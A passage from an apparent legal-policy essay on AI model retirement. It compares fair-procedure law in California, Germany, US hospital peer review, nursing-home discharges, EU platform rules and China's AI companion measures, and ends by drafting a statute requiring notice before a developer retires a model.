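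Storing the weights protects the model's interest only while somebody can still run them. Running them requires software that works on current hardware, and that software stops working unless engineers maintain it. Anthropic says that preserving the weights means it can make past models available again, but its commitment does not mention the software.

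## An insurer's list of doctors and a German stadium ban: fair procedure made by courts

Anthropic voluntarily gives notice of retirements and interviews its models. Courts have sometimes imposed similar duties on private bodies that had not promised to follow them, even though no statute required it. California courts do this through the common-law rule of fair procedure, and German courts do it by interpreting private law in light of constitutional rights. Neither approach requires a claimant to show state action.

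### Louis Potvin and MetLife

Louis Potvin, an obstetrician and gynaecologist in California, had practised for more than 35 years and had been president of his county's medical association. In 1990 the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company (MetLife) added him to two lists of "preferred providers", doctors who treated its customers at agreed rates. About 16,000 doctors took part. Potvin's contract allowed either side to end it "at any time, with or without cause" by giving 30 days' written notice.

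In July 1992 MetLife wrote that it would remove Potvin from its lists at the end of August. When he pressed for an explanation, the company replied that it did not have to give one, but that he failed its standard for malpractice history. That standard excluded any doctor who had faced more than two malpractice suits or had paid a total of $50,000 to resolve them. Patients had sued Potvin four times, all before he joined the lists. Three had abandoned their claims, and the fourth had settled for $713,000. MetLife did not respond when he asked for a hearing. Potvin said that he had to tell other insurers about his removal, that they then dropped him too, and that he kept only "a small fraction" of his patients.

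In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co* (2000), four of the California Supreme Court's seven justices held that an insurer may owe a doctor notice and a chance to respond before removing him from its list of doctors. Justice Kennard limited the duty to insurers so powerful that removal "significantly impairs" an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in a particular area, and so affects an important economic interest. Potvin's own loss of income was relevant but could not prove that MetLife had such power, because the test concerns doctors in general. The Court sent the case back for a trial judge to decide that question. An insurer with such power may still set its own standards, but each removal must be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair".

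MetLife argued that Potvin had given up any such right by signing a contract that allowed removal without cause. Kennard held that courts would not enforce the clause to the extent that it took away a right to fair procedure. Under constitutional due process, the contract can decide whether a person is owed a hearing, as it did for David Roth. California's duty of fair procedure comes instead from the private body's power over the person, so a contract written by the more powerful side cannot remove it.

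A hearing might not have saved Potvin's place. He did not deny the four suits or the settlement, so he failed the standard MetLife described. He could have argued that the standard was irrational, or asked for an exception because MetLife had accepted him after all four suits. As with James Loudermill's dismissal in Cleveland, a hearing mattered mostly as a chance to influence a discretionary decision.

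Justice Brown, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Court should not be making this policy. Bills to give doctors similar procedural rights had failed in two recent sessions of the California legislature. She noted that companies laid off thousands of textile workers and bank employees without anyone suggesting they were entitled to hearings, and accused the majority of making doctors a protected class. She also thought the test unworkable, because an insurer with a sizeable share of a regional market could not tell in advance whether it had too much power, and so would either hold hearings for everyone or give up trying to control costs.

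### From a benefit society to a private university

The rule began with disputes about money. In 1896 the California Supreme Court held that a mutual aid society of Swiss immigrants could expel a member only after reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to defend himself. He had contributed $1,000 of the society's $15,000.

*James v. Marinship* (1944) extended judicial control to a trade union. The union denied Black workers full membership, while its agreement with a shipbuilder made membership a condition of employment. The Court ruled that the union could not do both. Brown pointed out in *Potvin* that the workers in *Marinship* had won access to jobs, and that no amount of notice would have made the union's racial exclusion acceptable. Later decisions, however, did concern procedure.

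Two decisions, from 1969 and 1974, concerned a dentist named Pinsker, whom orthodontists' associations had rejected because he shared patients with a partner who lacked the required training. Pinsker could legally practise without joining, but he realistically needed membership for a full career in the specialty. The Court held that the associations had to give him a fair opportunity to answer their concern. In *Ezekial v. Winkley* (1977), a doctor had closed his practice and moved his family to Los Angeles to train as a surgeon at a Kaiser hospital. Kaiser dismissed him a year and a half into the four-year programme without notice or a hearing. The Court reasoned that dismissal would keep him out of every other surgical residency, and that people may have more protection against losing an important benefit than against being refused it in the first place.

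Brown argued that these earlier cases had all involved something close to a monopoly, and that the *Potvin* majority had abandoned that limit. She quoted Justice Mosk, who had dissented in *Ezekial* for a similar reason but joined the majority in *Potvin*.

The California Supreme Court extended the rule in *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023). The University of Southern California, a private university, had expelled Matthew Boermeester after finding that he had physically harmed a former girlfriend. The justices unanimously held that fair procedure applied, even though no single university controls access to a profession as the orthodontists' associations did. They reasoned that higher education is an important, "quasi-public" service and that a student expelled for violence may be unable to finish a degree anywhere else.

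Boermeester still lost on the main question. A lower court had held that he was entitled to a live hearing at which he or his lawyer could question the witnesses, directly or through the university's staff. The Supreme Court disagreed. A private organisation must give adequate notice of the charges and a meaningful opportunity to respond, but it has the main responsibility for designing the procedure, and a written reply is sometimes enough. The doctrine also requires an organisation to follow its own rules when it expels someone. USC had let Boermeester and his lawyer review the evidence, offered him a hearing, invited him to submit questions for his accuser, and given him an appeal. He chose to reply in writing.

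Fair procedure therefore requires less than constitutional due process, and it is unclear how neutral the decision-maker must be. Boermeester also complained that USC's investigator had acted as both investigator and judge, but the justices left that claim to the lower court.

This flexibility partly addresses Brown's concern about cost, since a letter and a reply are cheap, but not her argument that legislatures should make such rules. California's legislature has since done so for sexual violence cases at most universities that receive state money. Its statute, in force since 2021, overrides any conflicting court decision.

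### Applying the rule to a California developer

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so users could try to rely on this rule. Under *Potvin*, OpenAI's contractual right to discontinue its services for any reason would not by itself defeat a fair procedure claim. But users would have to show that the company had excluded them from something, and that the exclusion affected their work or an interest of similar importance.

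The organisations in the California cases had each singled out a person, usually because of something he had done. Retiring a model does not exclude anyone in particular. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, every user lost it. Subscribers kept their accounts and had broken no rule, so they would have had no charge to answer.

A footnote in *Potvin* comes closest to this situation. The Court expressed no view on whether an insurer would owe fair procedure if it reduced the total number of doctors on its lists to limit its service in an area or a medical field. Such an insurer would still have to choose which doctors to drop, and a doctor could argue that it had chosen badly. A developer that retires a model for everyone is more like an insurer that ends its list altogether, because it makes no judgement about any individual that a hearing could correct.

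Users would also have difficulty showing that a developer has enough power over their livelihoods. A small software company that built its product around one model may lose customers while it adapts to another. But *Potvin*'s test depends on what would happen to an ordinary, competent member of the field, and an ordinary programmer can usually switch to another company's model.

Users can also draw a broader argument from *Boermeester*, that AI services are now quasi-public. The 1967 article that the Court quoted in *Potvin* lists features that lead judges to treat a business as quasi-public, including the importance of its product, its public statements about that product, and its superior bargaining power. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users arguably has all three. But expulsion also damaged Boermeester's prospects at other universities, whereas losing GPT-4o does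 not make other AI companies less willing to accept a customer.

Winning would gain users little. A developer could probably comply by announcing a proposed retirement with its reasons, inviting written comments and considering them before deciding. The high cost of keeping an old model available would be a rational ground for going ahead. Users would still get more than GPT-4o's users did, because OpenAI gave them reasons but had already decided.

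The rule fits the closure of an individual account better, because the company usually accuses the user of misconduct. One developer's ban would rarely end a programmer's career. But if AI companies shared lists of banned customers, a mistaken accusation could shut someone out of most of the market, much as Potvin said other insurers dropped him after MetLife did.

A company accused of closing an account unfairly would probably also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that protects online services from many claims about content that other people provide. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court relied on it to reject claims by a writer whom Twitter had permanently suspended for her posts. She had sued over broken promises and unfair competition, but the defence could also apply to a fair procedure claim. It would be less useful to a developer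 that withdrew its own model, since that decision is not about other people's content.

The model itself would have no claim under the current rule. Fair procedure has protected people's membership of organisations, their education and their ability to earn a living, and Claude Opus 3 had none of these.

### A football fan and the German constitution

The fundamental rights in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, generally bind the state rather than private parties, but judges must take them into account when they interpret private law, especially provisions with open-ended wording. German lawyers call this *indirect horizontal effect* (*mittelbare Drittwirkung*). Judges weigh the rights of both sides and try to give each as much effect as possible. The weight of each side's rights depends on factors such as how unequal the parties are, how much society relies on the service, and how much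 social power one side has. Her electricity company's power did not help Catherine Jackson's case in the U.S. Supreme Court, because the Court asked only whether the state was responsible. The German approach is closer to the open comparison of interests that Erwin Chemerinsky recommended for the United States.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* applied this approach to a football fan. After a match in Duisburg in 2006, a group of FC Bayern Munich fans that included a sixteen-year-old clashed with home supporters. The police detained about 50 people, and prosecutors investigated him on suspicion of rioting. At the suggestion of the local police chief, the host club, MSV Duisburg, banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. Prosecutors dropped the case because any guilt would have been minor, but MSV Duisburg kept the ban without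 hearing him. Bayern expelled him and cancelled his annual pass. He lost in three civil courts and then complained to the Constitutional Court.

The Court started from the principle that private parties are free to choose whom they deal with. The fan's general freedom to do as he pleased, including watching football, could not outweigh the stadium owner's property rights. His argument from the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment was stronger. An organiser who opens an event to a large public without selecting individuals must have a factual reason for excluding someone if the exclusion would seriously affect that person's participation in social life. The Court added that a similar duty might arise where a private party has a monopoly or a structural advantage.

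Because organisers need a reason for a ban, they must make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, normally hear the person before imposing it, and give reasons on request so that he can challenge it in court. The Court required these procedural safeguards because a ban has a punitive effect. It saw no need for them in private dealings where one side may decide without regard to the other's concerns.

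The fan nevertheless lost. Organisers need only show a well-founded concern about future trouble, not prove a crime, and the civil courts had found that he knowingly associated with a violent group. He had no hearing before the ban, but the Constitutional Court considered it enough that he could respond to the club's reasons during his lawsuit. That is less than Loudermill received, because the ban had already taken effect. By then, the football association had changed its guidelines to provide for a hearing before a ban.

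German lawyers disagreed about how broadly the decision applied. The legal scholar Matthias Ruffert considered it a correct ruling on one set of facts. Verfassungsblog's *Warum der Stadionverbots-Beschluss weit mehr ist als nur Common Sense* (2018) ("why the stadium-ban order is far more than just common sense") replied that this view hardly explained why the judges had spent more than eight years on the case.

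### The Facebook rulings

In 2021 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, applied the same doctrine to Facebook, which had deleted users' posts and suspended their accounts for what it classed as hate speech. Appeal courts had disagreed about such cases. According to *Deplatforming auf Grund von Nutzungsregeln der Anbieter von Social Media-Plattformen* (2022), by the German parliament's research service, a Berlin court had suggested that platforms could not remove lawful opinions, while courts in Nuremberg and Dresden had upheld the platforms' own standards.

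The Federal Court of Justice took a position between them. A translation in Techdirt's *Top German Court Says Facebook Must Inform Users About Deleting Their Posts* (2021) shows that it allowed Facebook to impose standards stricter than the criminal law. But under Section 307 of the Civil Code, a company's standard terms are void if they put the customer at an unreasonable disadvantage. To avoid this, Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, explains, Facebook had to commit itself to:

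- tell users about the removal of a post, at least afterwards;
- tell them before it blocked an account;
- give the reason;
- let them respond, and then make a new decision.

Facebook's terms did not contain these commitments, so the clause that allowed it to remove posts and block accounts was void. The lawyer Niko Härting (2021), in *Facebook*, thought that the company could easily accept both rulings even though it had lost, because it could keep its strict standards as long as it added the missing procedure.

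In the meantime, courts can order a company to reverse its decision. OLG München's *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), a judgment of the Munich appeal court, ordered a social network to restore three posts and an account that it had deactivated in September 2022. The network could not rely on the user's alleged breach of its standards because its terms provided no binding procedure for hearing him. It had also failed to prove the serious reason that a provider needs to end a contract permanently and without notice. The user won only part of what he asked for and had to pay 64 percent of the costs.

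California courts look at how an organisation treated a particular person, whereas the Federal Court of Justice examined what Facebook promised every user in its terms. A German consumer can therefore challenge the terms even if a hearing would not have changed the result in her case.

### Applying the German cases to a retired model

The German cases concern decisions about individuals, often with an element of punishment. When a developer withdraws an AI model from everyone, no user is treated unequally. If it keeps the model for some customers, as Anthropic did when it let paying subscribers keep using Claude Opus 3, the others could complain of being excluded. But anyone can buy a subscription, and the cost of running the model is a factual reason for charging.

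The users in the Facebook cases could also rely on freedom of expression, because the company had removed posts for their content. Retiring a model does not penalise anyone's opinions. A clause that allows it would still have to be reasonable under Section 307, but a court would have little reason to require an individual hearing.

One passage in the Nuremberg court's 2020 judgment, from one of the two Facebook cases, helps developers. The court reasoned that a provider can end an open-ended contract with notice, even if the contract does not mention this, because the parties would otherwise be bound for ever. It left open how much notice the provider must give and whether it needs an objective reason, but suggested that not wanting to operate two sets of rules in parallel could be such a reason. A developer could make the same argument about running two generations of models, and has a stronger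 case if it continues the customer's contract with a newer model.

Users who depend heavily on a model have a better argument than most. The Constitutional Court accepted that a person's general liberty can affect private relations when a decision imposes an especially heavy burden or one party is at a structural disadvantage. It also left open whether the constitution's specific bans on discrimination, which cover disability, set a stricter standard than its general guarantee of equality. A disabled user who could not adapt to the replacement might rely on both points. The judge would have to weigh her interests against the developer's property and its freedom to run its business, so a longer transition is more likely than an order to keep the model.

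A court would probably turn first to the European Union's Digital Content Directive and its rules on changes to a service. The constitutional argument would matter mainly where those rules do not cover the case, for instance when the user is a business. The argument would not protect the model, because the Basic Law gives fundamental rights to human beings and, where the nature of the right allows, to organisations with legal personality.

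## Disciplining hospital doctors: statutes that give private bodies a reason to hold hearings

When the California Supreme Court required powerful insurers to give doctors a hearing before dropping them, Justice Brown objected that the legislature should make such rules. Legislatures have done so in two ways. A *mandate* orders a private body to follow a procedure and penalises it if it does not. A *safe harbour* makes the procedure optional but protects the body from lawsuits if it complies. Texas used a safe harbour for hospitals that withdraw life support, and Congress used one to encourage hearings for doctors whom hospitals discipline.

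### What a hospital gains from a hearing

American hospitals rely on committees of doctors to judge other doctors' work, a practice called peer review. A committee can recommend that the hospital restrict or end a doctor's "clinical privileges", the permission to treat patients there. The reviewers may be the doctor's local competitors, so a doctor who loses privileges can accuse them of breaking antitrust law. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in a local clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in proceedings to end his privileges at the town's only hospital. A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, which the court tripled, as the law requires.

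Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986, while Patrick's case was on appeal. Congress wrote in the Act's findings that the threat of damages "unreasonably discourages physicians" from taking part in effective peer review. It also wanted to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state where no one would learn of their record.

The Act protects a hospital's decision if the hospital reasonably believed that it was furthering the quality of care, made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts, gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, and reasonably believed that the facts justified the action. The standards in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* include a detailed procedure that is certain to count as adequate notice and a hearing:

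1. The hospital tells the doctor that it proposes to act against him, gives its reasons, and summarises his rights at a hearing. He has at least 30 days to request one.
2. If he does, the hospital sends a second notice with the time and place and a list of its witnesses. The hearing must be at least 30 days after that notice.
3. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides hears the case, or else an officer or panel whom the hospital appoints. An appointed officer or panel member must not be in direct economic competition with the doctor.
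4. The doctor may bring a lawyer, call and cross-examine witnesses, present relevant evidence that a court might exclude, and submit a closing statement in writing. He may also have a record made and buy a copy.
5. He receives the written recommendation and the hospital's written decision, each with reasons.

A hospital that omits a step does not automatically lose its protection, because it can still show that its procedure was fair in the circumstances. It can also suspend a doctor for up to 14 days while it investigates, or immediately if delay might put someone's health in imminent danger, provided that adequate procedures follow.

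In return, the hospital, the reviewers and the people who assist them do not have to pay damages under federal or state law. The immunity does not cover damages under civil rights laws, so a doctor who alleges racial discrimination can still seek them. It also does not stop the federal government or a state attorney general from suing. Because the immunity covers only damages, a doctor may also be able to ask a court to restore his privileges, although state courts differ on when they will do so. If he loses a suit that was frivolous or in bad faith, the court must make him pay the hospital's legal fees.

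The Act also imposes several mandates, mostly about reporting. Insurers and others who pay malpractice claims must report the payments, and face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one they fail to report. State medical boards must report when they discipline a doctor over his competence or conduct. A hospital must report any disciplinary action that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, and other hospitals must check the reports on him before they take him on. Congress used the immunity to enforce the hospitals' reporting duty. If a hospital substantially fails to report, the government can publish its name, and the hospital then loses immunity for peer review begun during a three-year period.

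The rule against competitors addresses the problem in Patrick's case but is narrower than the constitutional requirement of a neutral decision-maker. It applies only to the people who conduct the hearing, so a rival can still make the complaint or sit on the committee that investigates it. It also allows the hospital to appoint its own employees, even if the hospital would save money by removing the doctor.

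### How courts apply the presumption

Under the 1986 Act, courts must presume that a hospital met the standards unless the doctor proves by a preponderance of the evidence that it more likely than not failed to meet them. In most lawsuits, defendants have to prove that they qualify for an immunity. A judge deciding whether to send a case under the Act to trial asks if a reasonable jury could find that the doctor had overcome the presumption.

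Most doctors who challenge their discipline in court fail, partly because courts have read "reasonable belief" as an objective test. In *Austin v. McNamara* (1992), a neurosurgeon in California argued that his reviewers were hostile to him. The Ninth Circuit held that their motives did not matter if the information before them could reasonably support their decision.

A Dallas hospital temporarily restricted the privileges of a cardiologist, Lawrence Poliner, after he missed a blocked artery. A jury awarded him more than $360 million, which the trial judge reduced. In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008), the Fifth Circuit set aside the whole judgment because the hospital was immune. It held that a hospital could qualify for immunity even if it had broken its own bylaws, and that the reviewers' belief could be reasonable even if it later proved wrong. California's fair procedure rule,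 by contrast, generally requires an organisation to follow its own rules.

Doctors sometimes win these cases. In *Brown v. Presbyterian Healthcare Services* (1996), a New Mexico hospital took away a family doctor's obstetric privileges after a panel reviewed the charts of only two patients. The Tenth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that the hospital was not immune, since the jury could conclude that reviewing two charts was not a reasonable effort to obtain the facts.

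Critics, including the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, argue that this protects "sham peer review", in which a hospital uses the process to remove a rival or someone who has complained about patient safety. The hospital can pick a few bad outcomes from a long career, hold a formally correct hearing and rely on the presumption. Because the test is objective, evidence of a grudge is almost useless to the doctor, and a restriction on his record can follow him to every later employer.

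The main reply is that a hostile reviewer may still be right. If malice were enough to remove the immunity, almost any disciplined doctor could allege it and get to trial, and colleagues would again be reluctant to report dangerous work. Doctors can still win by showing that an investigation was superficial, as in the New Mexico case. Supporters of peer review add that hospitals seem to discipline too little. In 2009 the consumer group Public Citizen reported that nearly half of American hospitals had not reported restricting any doctor's privileges since the national data bank opened in 1990.

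That figure does not show that the reviews hospitals did hold were fair. It may also understate discipline, because a hospital can avoid a report by limiting a restriction to 30 days or less. The reply is a better reason to protect reviewers who make honest mistakes than to ignore strong evidence of bad faith. Even under an objective test, a court could treat such evidence as a reason to examine the investigation more closely.

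Retiring an AI model is clearly outside the 1986 Act. Immunity covers only decisions based on the competence or conduct of "an individual physician", and the statute defines a physician as a doctor or dentist whom a state allows to practise. The definition also includes any individual who falsely "holds himself or herself out" as one, but courts normally read "individual" as a human being, so a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor would probably not qualify. A hospital that withdrew an AI diagnostic tool for making mistakes would not owe the tool a hearing. Patients who lose a doctor they trust because the hospital removes his privileges get no hearing either.

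### Nursing homes: the right to stay during an appeal

In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, nursing-home patients lost their claim that the Constitution entitled them to notice and hearings, because private doctors and homes had decided to transfer them. Five years later, Congress required similar protections by statute in homes certified for Medicare or Medicaid, which most homes are.

Federal rules reproduced by the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services require a home to let a resident stay unless it can show one of six grounds for discharge. The home may discharge a resident whose needs it cannot meet, who has recovered enough to leave, who endangers others' safety, who endangers others' health, or who has not paid after reasonable notice. It may also discharge residents because it is closing. These rules go further than procedural due process, which leaves the permitted grounds to other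 law.

The resident normally receives written notice at least 30 days in advance, in a language and manner she understands. The notice must include the reason for the move, its date, her destination and how to appeal. The home sends a copy to the state's long-term care ombudsman, an official who represents residents' interests, so at least one person outside the home learns of the decision. If she appeals, the home cannot move her until the appeal is over, unless keeping her would endanger someone's health or safety.

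Under the eCFR's *Appeals of Discharges, Transfers, and Preadmission Screening and Annual Resident Review (PASARR)*, states must run the appeal system, so the person who decides does not work for the home. Eldridge had to live without disability benefits while he waited for his hearing, but a nursing-home resident normally keeps her bed during her appeal. This gives the home a reason to want the appeal resolved quickly.

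Closing an entire nursing home requires a different procedure. The *State Operations Manual*, the handbook for inspectors, quotes a rule that the home's administrator must normally give at least 60 days' notice, admit nobody new after giving it, and include a relocation plan that the state has approved. The plan is more useful to a resident than an individual appeal, which would do little for her because the closure does not depend on any fact about her.

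These rules do not apply to AI models, because they cover only residents of certified nursing homes. But they treat a move within a home differently from a closure, and a similar difference exists when a developer withdraws a model. A resident who moves to another bed in the same certified home has no right of appeal. ChatGPT subscribers who lost GPT-4o were in a similar position, since they kept their accounts and could use newer models. If a statute for AI users copied this exception, they would get no appeal, however much the old model mattered to them. The closure rule is a closer match for a company that ends a model for everyone. It requires at least 60 days' notice, the same period Anthropic promises, but Anthropic, unlike a nursing home, does not need approval for its plan to move users.

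### European rules for online platforms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), usually called the Digital Services Act, lets people challenge platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for users. If a host removes a user's content, restricts her account or ends her service because of what she posted, it must tell her why by the time the restriction begins. The explanation must include the facts, the law or contract term involved, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the decision.

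Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which make information from their users available to the public. Small companies are generally exempt. Platforms must accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision, and cannot use automated systems alone to decide them. A user can then go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body must be independent of the platform, although the platform usually pays the fees. Its decision does not bind either side. The user can still sue, and regulators can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the regulation.

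Article 17 covers ending a service "in whole or in part", but only when the company acts on the ground that *information provided by the recipient* was illegal or broke its terms. Retiring one model in a chatbot could count as ending a service in part, but it does not meet that condition. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o because of anything a particular user had written.

The rules could still apply to a company that lets users publish custom chatbots. If it removed one for breaking its content policy, the creator would be entitled to reasons. If the platform served the public and the company was large enough, she could also file a complaint and go to a dispute body. If the chatbot stopped working because the company had retired the underlying model, Articles 17, 20 and 21 would give her none of these rights. A company might therefore have an incentive to describe a disciplinary decision as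 a technical one.

An older EU regulation, 2019/1150, protects businesses that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. Under Article 4, a platform that ends its whole service to a business must normally send its reasons at least 30 days beforehand. The business can dispute the facts through an internal complaints system, though small platforms need not provide one. If the platform reverses its decision, it must restore the service. The platform must also name mediators in its terms, and trade associations can sue over breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws had made much of it unnecessary.

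Two phrases keep Article 4 from helping most businesses that build software on an AI model. The regulation covers "online intermediation services", which help businesses offer goods or services to consumers with a view to direct transactions between them. An API that supplies text to a company's software does not introduce the company to customers. Article 4 also concerns a decision about "a given business user", whereas a retirement affects every business that uses the model. An app store inside a chatbot would probably count as intermediation, so a developer that removed one company's app would have to give reasons. If retiring a model changed the platform's terms, Article 3 might help app makers a little, because it requires at least 15 days' notice of such changes, and longer if businesses need time for technical changes.

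| Law | Who gives notice, and when | Who decides a challenge | Main remedy | Does service continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 Act on doctors | Hospital, at least 30 days before the hearing | Arbitrator, or non-competing people chosen by the hospital | Hospital that complies owes no damages | Usually, except in short investigations and emergencies |
| Nursing-home rules | Home, 30 days before discharge or 60 before closure | State hearing system | Resident keeps her place | Yes, unless someone is in danger |
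| Digital Services Act | Hosting company, no later than the restriction | Platform's staff, then an outside body or court | Restored post or account, and fines | No |
| Regulation 2019/1150 | Platform, 30 days before ending all service to a business | Platform's staff, then a mediator or court | Restored service | Usually for the 30 days |

### China's rules on human-like AI services

China has a law that expressly covers ending some AI services. Its Interim Measures on human-like interaction services began as a draft in December 2025 and took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. They apply to services, such as AI companions, that are offered to the public in China and imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

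Article 20 requires a provider that stops such a service to tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, to promptly publish an announcement. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) has translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets no minimum notice period and does not require reasons. Other articles require providers to let users copy their chat records and to answer complaints within a stated time, but a complaint does not delay the shutdown.

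Whether Article 20 covers the retirement of a model depends on what counts as the service. A company that closes a companion app must give notice, but one that moves the same companion to a new model has not clearly stopped a service, even if users find that the companion's personality has changed. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the duty as applying when a provider ceases a service "entirely". The translated article does not contain that word, so a regulator could also apply the duty to the closure of a companion feature within a larger app. Replacing the model might also require a safety assessment under Article 22, which applies when new technology causes a major change in a service. The provider submits that assessment to the regulator, so users might still learn nothing beforehand.

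The Measures exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. OpenAI sells ChatGPT mainly as a general assistant, but some people used GPT-4o for emotional support. A regulator would have to decide whether the exclusion depends on the company's purpose or the users' behaviour. Latham & Watkins think the Measures are unlikely to apply to foreign providers outside China, so the Measures would probably not have helped GPT-4o's users.

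The penalties do little to enforce Article 20. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, they may order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000. An order to stop has no effect on a company that has already shut the service down, and the fine is small for a large company.

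The Measures also led companies to end services that users wanted to keep. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reported on 6 July that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen would remove companions created by users, and that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reported that Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same in June and that Qwen planned to start on 10 July. Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users, though not all of them used companions. It planned to remove them on 15 July, the day the notice duty took effect. Its users had at least nine days' notice, which might be enough under Article 20 because the article does not specify a notice period.

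The rules on emotional dependence and on minors probably worried these companies more than the duty to announce a shutdown. Still, a legislature that wants to protect people from losing a service has to consider whether the cost of complying with its rules will lead companies to withdraw it.

### Proposals on online games

People who buy online games can also lose them when a company turns off its servers. In 2024, Ubisoft shut down the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game, and buyers could no longer play it even alone. The YouTuber Ross Scott started the Stop Killing Games campaign in response. A European citizens' initiative linked to the campaign collected more than a million signatures, enough to require the European Commission to consider it and reply, though not to propose a law.

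The initiative asks that publishers leave games in a "functional (playable) state" when they end support. Publishers would not have to keep running servers or give up their intellectual property. They might release a version that works offline, or software that lets players run their own servers. The trade group Video Games Europe objects that private servers may lack protections against illegal content and data theft, and that the requirement would make some online-only games too expensive to produce.

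These proposals cover "videogames", so they would not apply to AI models. Applying the same principle to a model would mean publishing its weights or giving them to another company to run. That would preserve much more than notice or a hearing could, and would address many GPT-4o users' main complaint. The objections are also stronger for a model. Its weights may help competitors build newer products, and someone who obtains them can remove safeguards that the developer maintained on its own servers. A large model also needs expensive hardware, so ordinary users might still depend on a company to run it.

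Since January 2025, a more limited rule in California has generally barred companies from using words such as "buy" when selling digital goods unless they make clear that the customer is getting a licence or the customer acknowledges this. The law covers games, films, music and books that a seller could later withdraw, but does not require sellers to give notice before withdrawing them. It probably does not cover chatbot subscriptions, because it exempts subscriptions that give access only for their duration.

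### Why immunity might not persuade an AI developer

A safe harbour works by removing a liability the private body would otherwise face. Hospitals have good reason to follow the 1986 Act because a doctor who loses his career can claim large damages. Suppose a hearing costs $60,000, and the immunity it brings cuts a doctor's chance of winning $2 million from 10 percent to 1 percent. The hospital saves an expected $180,000 in damages, three times the cost of the hearing.

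A developer that retires a chatbot model has much less to save. Suppose that 500,000 people lose a model, that one in a thousand brings a claim, and that one in ten of those wins $240, the limit in OpenAI's contract for a $20-a-month subscriber. The developer would pay $12,000 in awards. Its legal fees could be higher, especially if many users started arbitrations together. But a serious review of objections would also be expensive, particularly if the model had to stay available until the review ended, so a rational developer might decline the offer.

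Immunity would be more valuable to a developer that had promised particular customers in writing to keep a model available, and those customers would have the most to lose from it. If a legislature had offered OpenAI immunity in exchange for notice and a comment period, subscribers could have lost their best claim, that the company broke Altman's October promise. Doctors covered by the 1986 Act at least get the right to question witnesses and a written explanation in return for what they give up.

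A mandate does not depend on existing liability, so it can protect people who have no claim in contract or tort. The nursing-home rules, for example, bind a home even if a resident could never have sued it successfully. But someone has to enforce a mandate, and each of the effective ones assigns enforcement to an identifiable body, such as the state hearing system for nursing homes or the European regulators for platforms. Nursing-home residents also keep their beds during an appeal, so the appeal can help them even if they win no damages. For a retired AI model, the nearest equivalent would be a rule that keeps the model running, or at least preserves its weights, until someone outside the company has considered the objections.

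## A statute for AI retirements: a worked draft and its legal limits

A law that kept a retired model available until an outsider had considered users' objections would have to settle who may object, what counts as a good objection and who pays for the servers in the meantime. The ten clauses below are an invented example of such a law, written as a state statute because states face legal limits that Congress does not.

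### Existing proposals

Scholars have proposed parts of this scheme. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companies publish a shutdown plan when they launch a companion. The plan might include insurance to pay for the servers, or a binding commitment to publish the code or hand the service to a steward. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes that governments use procurement and licensing to require a withdrawal report for AI that affects people's rights, safety or resources. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a paper that argues for "evidentiary model escrow". In an escrow, a third party holds something until an agreed event. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the #keep4o movement, cites another paper that treats the end of a model as a "dispossession" and argues that existing law does not adequately address it.

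The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would not require a developer to keep a model it wants to retire.

### Which retirements the draft covers

> **1. Coverage.** This Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers any model that such a developer first offers to the public after the Act takes effect and that at least 10,000 residents of this state use in any month. It does not cover models whose weights the developer has published.

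The FRONTIER Act would instead cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for developers that also pass revenue and spending thresholds. Training compute is a reasonable sign of how dangerous a model might be, but it does not measure how many people depend on it, since a companion app with devoted users can run on a small model. China's Measures cover services by function, which reaches the users most likely to be attached to a companion but few of those who rely on a model for work. A user count measures reliance more directly, although a developer cannot always see how many people use another company's product built on its API.

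The revenue threshold exempts small companies. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 set the same figure for its heaviest duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

> **2. Retirement.** A developer retires a model when it stops offering the model in a product or substantially changes the model's weights while keeping its name.

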